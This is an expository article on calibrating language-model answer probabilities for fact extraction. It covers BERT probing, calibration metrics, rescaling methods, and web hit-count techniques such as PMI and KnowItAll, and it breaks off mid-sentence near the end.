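# Correcting language-model answer probabilities with web search hit counts

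## Facts, answer probabilities, hit counts and calibration

A language model assigns probabilities to words in context, so it can complete an unfinished statement of fact with a list of possible answers, each with a probability. Anyone building a database of facts from these lists has to decide which answers to believe, and the probabilities are a poor guide. One proposal is to search the web for each completed statement and use the hit count, which is the search engine's estimate of how many pages match, to drop or reorder answers.

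Germany's borders make a convenient small case. Singhania (2025), in *High-coverage Information Extraction from Web and Narrative Texts*, a doctoral thesis, put the sentence "Germany and … share a border" to BERT, a language model from Google that fills in blanks. BERT's twelve most probable countries were these:

| Rank | Candidate | Probability | Borders Germany? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Austria | 0.168 | yes |
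| 2 | France | 0.136 | yes |
| 3 | Italy | 0.099 | no |
| 4 | Poland | 0.094 | yes |
| 5 | Switzerland | 0.071 | yes |
| 6 | Denmark | 0.039 | yes |
| 7 | Russia | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | Sweden | 0.031 | no |
| 9 | Norway | 0.031 | no |
| 10 | Belgium | 0.031 | yes |
| 11 | Turkey | 0.018 | no |
| 12 | Hungary | 0.017 | no |

Six of Germany's nine neighbours appear here. The Czech Republic, Luxembourg and the Netherlands are missing, and Italy, which does not border Germany, outranks four countries that do. For Austria, the top candidate, the search query is "Germany borders Austria". The same query with Italy should match fewer pages, since the statement is false and few people have reason to write it. Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum (2023) tried this with Bing in *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models*. However, a page can contain all three words without being about a border.

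### Triples, blanks and probabilities

Databases of facts such as Wikidata store each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Germany, borders, Austria). To test whether a language model has learned a fact, researchers write the triple as a sentence, hide the object and see how the model fills the gap. The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) credits this kind of sentence, called a cloze prompt, to a 1953 paper by Taylor. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues made cloze prompts the standard test with a collection called LAMA. They wrote one template per relation by hand ("X was born in Y"), filled in the subjects from existing databases, and checked how highly each model ranked the true object.

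An object's probability depends heavily on the prompt's wording as well as on the model. Singhania and colleagues wrote 50 prompts for each of their relations. When the prompt "X borders …" ended with a full stop, BERT's top candidate was a real neighbour for 80% of countries, compared with 13% without the full stop. Because scores depend on the prompt, Petroni and colleagues treat their own as a lower bound on a model's knowledge.

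BERT is a masked language model: in training it learned to restore words that a special mask symbol had replaced. From the words on both sides of the gap it computes a vector for the masked position, and from that vector a raw score, or logit, z for every entry in a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word fragments (tokens). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

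All 30,000 probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The probability of a candidate object is called its object probability. Most words in the vocabulary could not be countries, so Singhania and colleagues took the 500 most probable entries for each prompt and removed stop words and words of the wrong type. On average, about 120 words remained, and these form the candidate list, in order of probability.

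One gap holds one token, which is awkward for "Czech Republic". LAMA avoided the difficulty by testing only single-token objects. A generating model, which produces text from left to right, copes more naturally, because it gives a probability to each token in light of everything before it, and the probability of the whole answer is the product:

P(w₁ … wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

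If "Czech" has probability 0.03 and "Republic" after it has probability 0.9, the full name gets the product, 0.027. Singhania's thesis uses a similar method with a masked model, running it repeatedly and multiplying the resulting probabilities. Since no factor exceeds 1, extra tokens cannot raise the product, which puts long names at a disadvantage whether or not they are correct.

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) scores whole sentences instead. For a generating model, it adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", does the same for "Balach Marri died in Iran" and the other options, and applies softmax across that closed list. For a masked model, it hides the tokens one at a time and adds up their log-probabilities in the same way. This allows direct comparison of the two kinds of model, but the resulting confidence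 depends on which other options are on the list.

### One correct object or several

The relation between countries and capitals is one-to-one, because a capital belongs to one country and a country usually has one capital. Birthplace is many-to-one: a person has one birthplace, but many people can share it. Borders, spoken languages and instruments played are many-to-many, so one subject can have many correct objects and the same object can be correct for many subjects. Petroni and colleagues found that the larger version of BERT ranked the right object first for 74.5% of facts in one-to-one relations, 34.2% in many-to-one relations and 24.3% in many-to-many relations. The one-to-one figure comes from only two relations and 937 facts. Before ranking each object, they removed the other known correct ones from the list, so competition between correct answers does not explain the low many-to-many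 figure.

When there are several correct objects, the object probability also stops making sense as a probability of truth. Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so nine neighbours cannot each have a probability near 1. Even a model that put all its probability on the right nine would give them 0.11 on average, so Austria's 0.168 does not indicate doubt that Austria is a neighbour. Iceland has no land neighbours, yet the probabilities for a prompt about its borders still sum to 1 over the vocabulary. The object probability estimates how likely a word is to fill the gap, given that some word does, and not whether the completed sentence is true.

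### What "calibrate" can mean

Singhania and colleagues say they used Bing to "calibrate and select" objects. In practice, they kept only candidates with a hit count above zero, re-ranked the list, and judged the outcome by the quality of the accepted answers. Elsewhere in machine learning, calibration has the narrower meaning of giving each candidate a probability that matches how often candidates with that probability are correct. This is a separate task from ranking the candidates or choosing which to accept.

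Ordering, also called discrimination, is how well a score ranks true objects above false ones, whatever its scale. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect order gives 1. Germany's list has six correct and six incorrect candidates, which make 36 pairs. The correct candidate scores higher in 29 pairs and ties in two (Belgium with Sweden and with Norway), so AUROC is 30/36, or 0.83.

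Accepting some answers and rejecting the rest means choosing a cutoff in the ranked list. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct answers that are accepted. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both precision and recall are high. For Germany, four of the top five answers are correct, so accepting those five gives a precision of 0.80 but a recall of only 4/9, or 0.44. Accepting all twelve gives a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.67. F1 is 0.57 in both cases, although a user would hardly consider the two lists equivalent.

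Re-ordering a model's answers by hit count cannot recover valid objects that the model never proposed. These omissions lower recall but don't affect AUROC, so the table's AUROC is the same despite its three missing neighbours. Singhania and colleagues found that BERT failed to generate 27.75% of the valid objects across their seven relations.

Stating a probability is the task that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, have in mind. Their definition asks that among all predictions made with confidence p, a fraction p be correct: of 100 answers at 0.8, about 80 should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates the shortfall. It sorts n answers into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers nₘ that it holds:

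ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The result depends somewhat on how the bins are chosen. When most scores fall in a narrow range, some equal-width bins are nearly empty, so Kissling and colleagues prefer bins that hold equal numbers of answers.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. It needs no bins. Lower scores are better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 gives a score of exactly 0.25. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a good score could be due to either.

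*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) distinguishes a language model's calibration on the next token from its calibration on the answer to a question. A model could predict the next word of web text with well-calibrated probabilities and still mislead anyone who took those probabilities as the odds that a fact is true. Only calibration on answers bears on whether to believe a claim such as "Germany borders Italy".

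### Ten answers with a perfect order and bad probabilities

Suppose a model proposes ten neighbours for some country. Five are correct, with object probabilities of 0.19, 0.17, 0.15, 0.13 and 0.11. The other five are wrong, with probabilities of 0.09, 0.07, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. Every correct answer has a higher probability than every wrong one, so AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.10 would give perfect precision and recall.

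The scores are very poor as probabilities. With bins of width 0.1, the upper bin holds the five correct answers and has an average confidence of 0.15 and an accuracy of 1, a gap of 0.85. The lower bin has an average confidence of 0.05 and an accuracy of 0, a gap of 0.05. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.45. The Brier score is 0.363, worse than assigning 0.5 to every answer.

Adding 0.80 to every score above 0.10 and leaving the rest unchanged moves the correct answers' scores to between 0.91 and 0.99. ECE drops to 0.05 and the Brier score to 0.003. AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the scores, which this monotonic change preserves.

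| Scores for the ten answers | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original object probabilities | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.363 |
| After the monotonic rescaling | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.250 |

The bottom row shows the opposite failure. A flat 0.5 is perfectly calibrated because half the answers are correct, but it can't distinguish the correct answers from the wrong ones. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) makes the related point that a predictor can have a high calibration error even when its top answer is always right.

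In the Germany example, BERT gives Italy a higher probability than Poland, so any increasing function of its probabilities will still rank Italy higher. Correcting the order requires information that the probabilities don't contain, which hit counts might provide. If bad calibration were the only fault, a few hundred labelled answers and a standard rescaling method would be enough to fix it without searching the web.

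### Standard rescaling methods

Three such methods appear throughout the literature. All three leave the model unchanged and learn a correction from answers already marked right or wrong. Guo and colleagues assume that these answers come from the same distribution as those the correction will later be applied to.

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number T before the softmax. Values of T above 1 flatten the distribution, and values below 1 sharpen it. Mattei and Loureiro show that raising each probability to the power 1/T and renormalising gives the same result, so the method works without access to the logits. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the scores that never changes which answer ranks first.

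Platt scaling fits a logistic curve, q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b))), to a single score z, with a and b chosen so that q matches the observed outcomes as closely as possible. If a is positive, ranking the answers by q gives the same order as ranking them by z.

Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error, without assuming a particular curve. It never reverses the order of two answers, but it can give neighbouring scores the same value, and these new ties may change AUROC slightly.

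Temperature scaling did best in most of the tests that Guo and colleagues ran. For a 110-layer image classifier with 100 possible labels, it cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, compared with 5.0% for isotonic regression. On a set of newsgroup posts the gain was smaller, from 8.0% to 4.1%. But each item in those tasks has exactly one right label, while a list of neighbours can have several right answers. Temperature scaling keeps the total probability at 1, so in the ten-answer example, halving the temperature raises the average for the five correct answers from 0.15 to 0.175, and no temperature can raise that average above 0.20. Platt scaling and isotonic regression suit such lists better because they can treat each candidate as a separate yes-or-no question, so the probabilities don't have to add up to 1.

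Temperature scaling also preserves order only within a single prompt. Suppose one prompt has two candidates at 0.50 each, and another has a top candidate at 0.45 and 55 others at 0.01 each. Halving the temperature leaves the 0.50 unchanged but raises the 0.45 to 0.97. Temperature scaling can therefore change an AUROC computed over answers pooled from many prompts, even though the order within each prompt stays the same.

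## How raw probabilities mislead, and corrections that need no web data

Searching the web for every candidate answer is worthwhile only if hit counts improve on the model's own probabilities, even after any correction that uses the model alone. In an early test, the raw probabilities did badly. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, gave multiple-choice questions to three text-generating models, T5, BART and GPT-2. They computed the probability of each listed answer and divided it by the total for the list, so that the resulting confidences summed to 1.

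A 3-billion-parameter version of T5 answered 31% of the questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.231. Training it further on other question-answering datasets raised its accuracy to 77% and cut its ECE to 0.095. On a harder set of questions, however, the further-trained model's accuracy was 44% and its ECE was 0.222. For the large version of GPT-2, the extra training raised accuracy from 27% to 41% but left ECE at 0.24. Most confidences were close to 0 or 1. In one example, the model assigned a confidence of 1.00 to respiration as the process that produces oxygen and sugar, and 0.00 to photosynthesis.

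Temperature scaling helped a model that Jiang and colleagues had already tuned for calibration, roughly halving its ECE on the harder questions, from 0.144 to 0.075. However, they had to learn the temperature on datasets other than the test sets. They got 1.35, but the best value for the main test sets was 1.13, so the correction flattened the confidences on those sets too much.

### Confidence in triples

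Kissling and colleagues measured calibration on triples directly. They tested ten generative models and six masked ones, with between 109 million and 7 billion parameters, on 7,731 triples from 60 relations. Of the relations, 46 are many-to-one, with 6.5 options per question on average, and 14 are one-to-one, with 60 options per question. None is many-to-many, so the test has no questions with several correct answers, such as which countries border Germany.

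Intrinsic confidence, one of the three kinds compared, uses a single wording of the fact. It is either the softmax probability of the top option (base confidence) or the margin between the top two. If those options have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, the base confidence is 0.50 and the margin is 0.20.

Structural consistency uses five wordings of the same prompt. Suppose the model gives Afghanistan as a person's place of death for three of them, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and Iran for the other two, with 0.6 and 0.5. Afghanistan is the majority answer, with an agreement score of 3/5. Its average confidence is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/5, or 0.48, because wordings that produced another answer count as zero. Kissling and colleagues also tried a more cautious rule, which picks the answer from the wording with the lowest confidence. That rule picks Iran here, with an average of (0.6 + 0.5)/5,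 or 0.22.

The test for semantic grounding was to insert "possibly", "certainly" or a phrase such as "I'm 75% confident that" into the sentence and check whether the model's probabilities changed to match.

The table gives the calibration error for five of the models, using bins with equal numbers of answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Base | Margin | Average, by vote | Average, least confident wording |
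|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (masked) | 18.1% | 0.454 | 0.295 | 0.298 | 0.218 |
| RoBERTa-large (masked) | 21.1% | 0.441 | 0.291 | 0.228 | 0.144 |
| GPT-2 large | 21.5% | 0.236 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.070 |
| OPT-6.7B | 42.8% | 0.154 | 0.069 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-7B | 62.4% | 0.077 | 0.046 | 0.081 | 0.042 |

Raw confidence was too high in nearly every model, and worst in the masked ones. RoBERTa-large and GPT-2 large are about equally accurate, yet RoBERTa's calibration error is almost twice as large. Kissling and colleagues suspect the scoring method, because a masked model never learns a probability for a whole sentence and they had to build one from its predictions for separate blanks. This matters for any test built on BERT, since its raw scores are an easy baseline to beat. Subtracting the runner-up's probability from the top answer's is alone enough to cut BERT-base's error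 by a third.

The cautious rule can change the answer as well as the confidence, so the right-hand column's better results aren't a like-for-like improvement. The voting column counts a failed vote as zero error. Using five wordings also takes five times as much computation as using one. The agreement score did poorly without the probabilities. For BERT-base, its Brier score under voting was 0.408, much worse than that of a constant confidence of 0.5.

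Inserting "certainly" worsened calibration in all 16 models, while "possibly" improved it slightly in the largest ones. The inserted phrases also reduced accuracy, by as much as 15 percentage points for Gemma-7B.

All these errors depend on the length of the list. The generating models' average base error was 0.475 on a separate benchmark with four options per question, compared with 0.213 on the triples.

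### Short factual questions in current models

Newer base models, which are trained only to predict text, do much better on some tests. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had already found that large models were well calibrated when choosing among explicit options, if the format suited them. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* extended this to open questions, including short factual ones from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, used another model to group answers with the same meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones were about as well calibrated as the large ones.

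The proposed explanation is that training penalises miscalibration. If a model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from them would reduce its training loss. A model can learn that adjustment if it can predict, before answering, how its answers will divide among the possible meanings.

Most people use models that have had further training, and that training often undoes the calibration. In the same study, instruction-tuned models were typically overconfident. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that such training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) attributes the problem to rewards that depend only on whether an answer is right, because they penalize a confident error no more than a hesitant one.

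Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and by the time they reach the answer, its probability may be close to 1 whether or not it is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) therefore took the probabilities for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 235B on SimpleQA from a point 95% of the way through the reasoning.

The good results for base models come from testing one answer per question, with the probabilities of all its wordings added together, so they don't apply to a list of neighbours.

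### Wordings, common objects and prompts

A language model splits probability among different wordings of the same answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but the model also gives probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. That leaves less for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" may win. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the correct answer "devoted" with "dedicated", its probability rose from 0.04 to 0.94. For Germany, "Netherlands" and "Holland" would compete in the same way.

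This competition can't always change the answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines its size as the probability that synonyms take from the listed options:

SFC = Σ over options ℓ of [P(all wordings of ℓ) − P(ℓ)]

If two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30, only 0.15 remains for everything else. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of the weaker option, that option would reach only 0.45, still below 0.55. Competition from synonyms matters when the probability outside the listed options exceeds the gap between the top two.

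Models also favour common objects, whatever the subject. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) hid the subject in the prompt "X is affiliated with the … religion", and BERT-base gave "Christian" a probability as high as 90%. With no subject given, that figure reflects the prompt and the training text. The same bias would raise "Christian" in the ranking even if the subject were a Buddhist monk.

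*Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) measures this preference by the entropy of the probabilities with the subject hidden. Entropy is highest when all objects are equally likely. Prompts optimised by an algorithm showed a stronger bias than hand-written ones, so a prompt may score well on a benchmark partly because it leads the model to guess common answers.

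Prompt wording also changes the order of answers, as the full stop in Singhania's border prompts did. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) found that adding the word "a" to one prompt made BERT answer "bishop" more than five times as often. Larger models are more consistent, but wording still often changes their answers. In Kissling and colleagues' test, Gemma-7B gave the same answer to all five wordings for only about 40% of triples, and the largest GPT-2 for 16%. Keeping only unanimous answers raised accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points over a simple vote in most of the models compared, but discarded most of the answers.

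### Dividing by a neutral prompt

If the trouble is that some answers are probable whatever the question, one remedy is to divide by that general probability. The survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) describes an earlier method that estimates the bias from neutral examples and then corrects for it. Holtzman and colleagues' version needs only one neutral prompt for each task:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | neutral prompt)

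The logarithm of this ratio is a form of PMI, computed from the model's own probabilities. It reduces competition between wordings as well as the bias towards common answers. Suppose the probability of writing "whirlpool bath" is the probability of the concept times the probability of choosing those words for it. If the second probability is the same under both prompts, it cancels in the ratio, and every wording of the concept gets the same score.

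This example of the effect uses invented numbers for a musician who plays the guitar and the theremin, a rare electronic instrument. The neutral prompt is "Someone plays the …".

| Instrument | Does the musician play it? | Probability with the name | Probability with "someone" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar | yes | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Piano | no | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Theremin | yes | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 80 |
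| Hurdy-gurdy | no | 0.0002 | 0.000001 | 200 |

The piano has a higher raw probability than the theremin. The ratio reverses their order, because naming the musician makes the theremin 80 times more likely and the piano slightly less likely. But the ratio also ranks the hurdy-gurdy first, based on two probabilities too small to trust. The guitar gains little even when it is the correct answer, because it was already likely. The division also discards how common each instrument is, which is relevant to whether a musician plays it.

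Holtzman and colleagues tested the score on 16 sets of multiple-choice questions, where a short list of options limits the hurdy-gurdy problem. With the largest GPT-3 model, the score was best or tied for best on 62.5% of the sets. It raised accuracy from 33% with raw probability to 58% on one set of science questions, but lowered it from 74% to 63% on another set, whose answers were often stock phrases.

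They attribute the gains to wording competition, but their test of that explanation is less convincing. They rearranged questions about cause and effect so that the model scored the same sentence after each option, which removed the competition. If the explanation is right, raw probability should then have done better. It did better in four of eight models, the same in one and worse in three, including the largest.

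### Changing the relation

A model may rank an object highly just because it often appears near the subject. Dong, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models*, check for this by keeping the subject and replacing the relation with a wrong one. Their score, contrastive knowledge assessment (CKA), is:

CKA(s, r, o) = [P(o | s, r) + α] / [average of P(o | s, r′) over wrong relations r′ + α]

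Here s, r and o are the subject, relation and object. A score above 1 means the right relation makes the object more likely. The small constant α stops tiny probabilities from producing huge ratios. For instance, adding 0.001 to both probabilities in the instrument table would cut the hurdy-gurdy's ratio from 200 to 1.2 and leave the theremin's at 27.

CKA suits relations with several correct objects, because it compares each object only with itself under another relation. In one of the paper's examples, the model's top three neighbours for Germany are France, Russia and Austria. The Czech Republic isn't among them but still passes, with a score of 4.45.

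Another example concerns the Indian philosopher Adi Shankara. The model ranks "Hindu" first for both "Adi Shankara is affiliated with the … religion" and "Adi Shankara is against the … religion". The CKA score is 0.98, so the method concludes that the model hasn't learned the fact. That is a reasonable conclusion about the model, but the triple is true, and anyone using CKA to filter a database would discard it.

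By this standard, T5 failed on 45% to 51% of the facts tested, depending on the model's size and the sample. All of those facts were true, so the figures don't measure how many false triples would pass. Someone also has to write the wrong relations by hand, three for each relation in this study. The "calibration" in the paper's title is a separate step that trains extra parameters on the correct facts, so it doesn't help when the goal is to find those facts.

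### Comparing across many prompts

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, combine a comparison across relations with one across subjects. Their knowledge assessment risk ratio (KaRR) is the geometric mean of the two:

KaRR = √[ P(o | s, r) / P(o | s) × P(o | s, r) / P(o | r) ]

P(o | s) averages over possible relations and P(o | r) over possible subjects. If the theremin has a probability of 0.04 for our musician, 0.002 when averaged over relations and 0.0005 when averaged over musicians, the two ratios are 20 and 80, and KaRR is 40. Each probability is itself a weighted sum over different names for the subject and object and about six phrasings of each relation. This deals directly with competing wordings and makes the score less dependent on any one prompt.

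People rated how reliably GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, produced the right answer for each of 410 facts. KaRR's rank correlation with their ratings was 0.43 (Kendall's τ), compared with 0.32 for averaging probabilities over several prompts and 0.17 for checking the top answer. The ratings concern what the model had learned, which is not quite the same as whether a proposed fact is true.

In a second test, which is closer to filtering, Dong and colleagues made false facts by replacing the objects of true ones with common but wrong objects, then counted how many true and false facts each method accepted. The shares of true facts below follow from the differences they report.

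| Method | True facts accepted | False facts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Object is the model's top answer | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Object is in the top ten | 17.0% | 64.3% |
| Average probability over prompts above 0.13 | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| KaRR above 22 | 16.9% | 1.9% |

KaRR accepts as many true facts as the top-ten rule and hardly any of the false ones. The test favours it, because the false objects were the ones the model rated most probable with the subject missing, and one of KaRR's ratios divides out that bias. KaRR also misses five true facts in six. Some of these are facts the model hasn't learned, but the subject ratio is also capped for common objects. If the guitar gets a quarter of the probability before the musician is specified, the ratio can never exceed 4.

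The method requires many runs of the model for each fact, and access to its token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Comparing true and false conditions

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, keep the whole claim fixed and change only the instruction before it. They compute the probability q₁ of the claim after a description of factual statements and q₀ after a description of non-factual ones, averaging over five pairs of descriptions and adjusting for length. The confidence is

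σ(log q₁ − log q₀ + log[π / (1 − π)])

where σ is the logistic function and π is the assumed share of true claims. A rare name or an awkward phrase lowers both probabilities, so much of its effect cancels.

The tests covered 12 sizes of Qwen and Gemma models, up to 14 billion parameters, on true and false statements in eight languages. The method's mean ECE was 0.115, against 0.129 for raw sequence probability, and its mean AUROC was 0.689, against 0.567. In English, it separated true claims from false much better (AUROC 0.778 against 0.552) but was less well calibrated (ECE 0.158 against 0.123). Its low average ECE came mainly from Hindi and Thai, where its confidences stayed near 0.5 and barely separated true claims from false. Asking the model whether each claim was true, and comparing its probabilities for "True" and "False", gave about the same mean AUROC, 0.694.

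ECE depends heavily on π, the assumed share of true claims. The test set was balanced, and when Srey and colleagues made the true share extreme but left π at one half, ECE rose from about 0.1 to 0.4. BERT's candidate lists for borders are far from balanced, since most of the words on them are wrong. Setting π correctly brought ECE down to as little as 0.04 but didn't change the ranking.

None of these corrections uses evidence from outside the model. If the training text had led a model to associate Italy with Germany's borders in particular, Italy would be more probable after "Germany borders" than after a neutral prompt or a wrong relation, and the ratios would raise its score. Jiang and colleagues did try one outside source, adding the opening sentences of a relevant Wikipedia article to each question. On the harder questions, this lowered ECE from 0.144 to 0.130, a much smaller improvement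 than temperature scaling gave, and accuracy hardly changed.

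## The theory of repeated mention as evidence

Hit counts bring in evidence from outside the model, and Bayes' rule gives the weight they deserve. In its odds form, the rule starts with the odds that a candidate is true, judged from the model's score alone. It multiplies them by how much likelier the observed count is for a true candidate than for a false one:

odds(true | score, count) = odds(true | score) × P(count | true) / P(count | false)

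The last fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Odds are the probability of being true divided by the probability of being false, so a probability of 1/3 corresponds to odds of 0.5. An object probability must first be converted into a probability of truth, for example by Platt scaling.

Here is an example with invented numbers. One in three candidates with a certain score borders the country in question. The query matches at least 100 pages for 60% of true neighbours and 10% of false ones. A candidate with at least 100 pages therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.10, or 6, which raises its odds from 0.5 to 3 and its probability from 0.33 to 0.75. A candidate with fewer pages has a ratio of 0.40/0.90, or 0.44, which lowers its probability to 0.18.

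Filtering out every candidate with zero hits is stricter than this calculation, because it rejects those candidates regardless of the model's score. This makes sense only if true candidates almost never have zero hits.

Strictly, the likelihood ratio should come from candidates with the same model score. Using a single ratio for all scores requires the count and the score to be independent among true candidates and also among false ones. The two can still be correlated over the whole list, since both tend to be higher for true candidates.

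This condition fails if the model and the count tend to be wrong about the same candidates. Suppose the model gives Italy a high score because many pages mention Germany and Italy together, and those pages also match the search query. Among false candidates with high scores, the share with at least 100 pages might then be 40% instead of 10%. The likelihood ratio would drop from 6 to 1.5, and the probability would rise from 0.33 to only 0.43, instead of the 0.75 given by the general ratio of 6.

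### Dividing by the candidate's own count

A count also depends on how common the candidate's name is. France appears on far more pages than Luxembourg does, so a false statement about France may match more pages than a true one about Luxembourg. In 2001 Turney, in *Mining the Web for Synonyms*, dealt with this by applying pointwise mutual information (PMI) to hit counts from the AltaVista search engine. The task was a multiple-choice vocabulary test. For a problem word and a choice, PMI is

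log₂ [ P(problem and choice) / (P(problem) × P(choice)) ]

The ratio is 1 if the two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and higher if they attract each other. Taking the logarithm doesn't affect the order of the choices, and neither does P(problem), which is the same for all of them. What remains is a ratio of two hit counts:

score(choice) = hits(problem near choice) / hits(choice)

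One question asked which of four words is closest in meaning to "levied". The counts below leave out pages with "not" near the words, which is how Turney excluded antonyms. "Near" means within ten words.

| Choice | Pages with "levied" nearby | Pages with the choice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| imposed | 2,299 | 1,147,535 | 0.0020034 |
| believed | 80 | 2,246,982 | 0.0000356 |
| requested | 216 | 7,457,552 | 0.0000290 |
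| correlated | 3 | 296,631 | 0.0000101 |

"Requested" appears near "levied" more often than "believed" does, but it is such a common word that dividing by its total hit count gives it a lower score. The score for "correlated" comes from three pages, and ratios based on such small counts are unreliable.

On 80 questions from a test of English as a foreign language, the method got 73.75% right, while applicants to US colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5%. The method's score fell to 62.5% when the words could appear anywhere on the same page instead of close together. On a second set of 50 questions, which gave each word in a sentence, adding one word of context to the query raised the score from 66% to 74%. Both results matter for triples, because a query that only requires "Germany" and "Italy" to appear on the same page doesn't test whether the countries share a border.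 Turney suspected that the method worked because of the sheer size of AltaVista's index, which held 350 million pages.

### Voting on answers

Question-answering systems of the same period used repetition to choose between candidate facts. *Scaling Question Answering to the Web* (Kwok, Etzioni and Weld, 2001) describes MULDER, which sent several versions of a question to Google and extracted candidate answers from the resulting pages. It scored each candidate by how close it was to important words from the question, then grouped candidates that shared a word and added up their scores. For a question about the first American in space, "Alan B. Shepard" with 2 points and "Shepard" with 1 would together score 3 and beat "John Glenn" with 2.

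The paper states that MULDER "assumes the truth will prevail and occur more often". One page that Google returned listed the claim that John Glenn was the first American in space under the heading "Common misconceptions in Astronomy". A count would include that page as support for Glenn. Even so, voting doubled the share of 200 test questions for which MULDER's top answer was right, from 17% to 34%. Some of that gain must come from merging different forms of the same name, which would help even if every page were reliable.

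Magnini, Negri and colleagues, in *Is It the Right Answer?* (2002), came closer to checking a completed triple. They used AltaVista to count pages where the keywords of a question and a proposed answer appeared near each other. An exact statement such as "The capital of the USA is Washington" matched too few pages, so they searched for "capital", "USA" and "Washington" close together in any wording. If the question's keywords alone matched too few pages, the program dropped them one at a time. For "Which river in US is known as Big Muddy?", it dropped "river" and "known" before finding 28 pages. The answer "Mississippi River" then had a PMI score of 55.5 and "Mississippi" had 11.8, while every wrong answer scored below 1.

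Their best results came from a formula that corrects for common answers less strongly than PMI does:

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer)^(2/3)

The compromise divides the number of pages an answer shares with the question by the answer's own hit count raised to the power 2/3. An exponent of 0 would rank answers by shared pages alone, and an exponent of 1 would rank them as PMI does. If one answer is a thousand times rarer than another, PMI multiplies its relative score by 1,000, and the compromise multiplies it by 100. The smaller correction boosts rare answers with chance matches less.

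On 2,726 question-answer pairs, the compromise agreed with human judges 81.25% of the time, compared with 79.56% for PMI and 52.99% for a baseline that looked for the answer in ten retrieved documents. The rule accepted an answer if its score was a large enough fraction of the best score for that question. Magnini and colleagues warn that this rule may work less well when fewer of the answers are right. Their test set had up to three right and three wrong answers per question, which made it far more balanced than BERT's candidate lists.

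### From thresholds to probabilities in KnowItAll

The systems so far rank answers without saying how likely each one is to be true. Etzioni, Cafarella and colleagues (2004), in *Web-Scale Information Extraction in KnowItAll*, wanted a probability for every fact. Their system, KnowItAll, searched for phrases such as "cities such as" and collected the names that followed. It then checked each name I against several telling phrases D, such as "city of …", using

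PMI(I, D) = hits(D with I) / hits(I)

The score for Boston is the number of pages with "city of Boston" divided by the number with "Boston". Raw counts favoured common names, whether or not they belonged to cities. For example, "city of California" had more hits than the same phrase with the names of many small cities. Dividing works less well for words with several meanings. Normal is a city in Illinois, but its score is low because most pages containing the word have nothing to do with Illinois. The ratio measures whether a city is the word's usual meaning, although the task only requires it to be a possible one.

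KnowItAll could also check relations between two things. "Harrison Ford in Star Wars" had many hits, while "Harrison Ford in Jurassic Park" had hardly any. This is the same kind of query as "Germany borders Austria".

To get from scores to probabilities, KnowItAll first chose 20 names with high average PMI as examples of cities, and took an equal number of names from other classes as counterexamples. For each phrase, it found the PMI threshold that best separated the two groups. It then used further examples to estimate how often cities and non-cities passed. A new name passed or failed the threshold for each of five phrases, and Bayes' rule combined the results:

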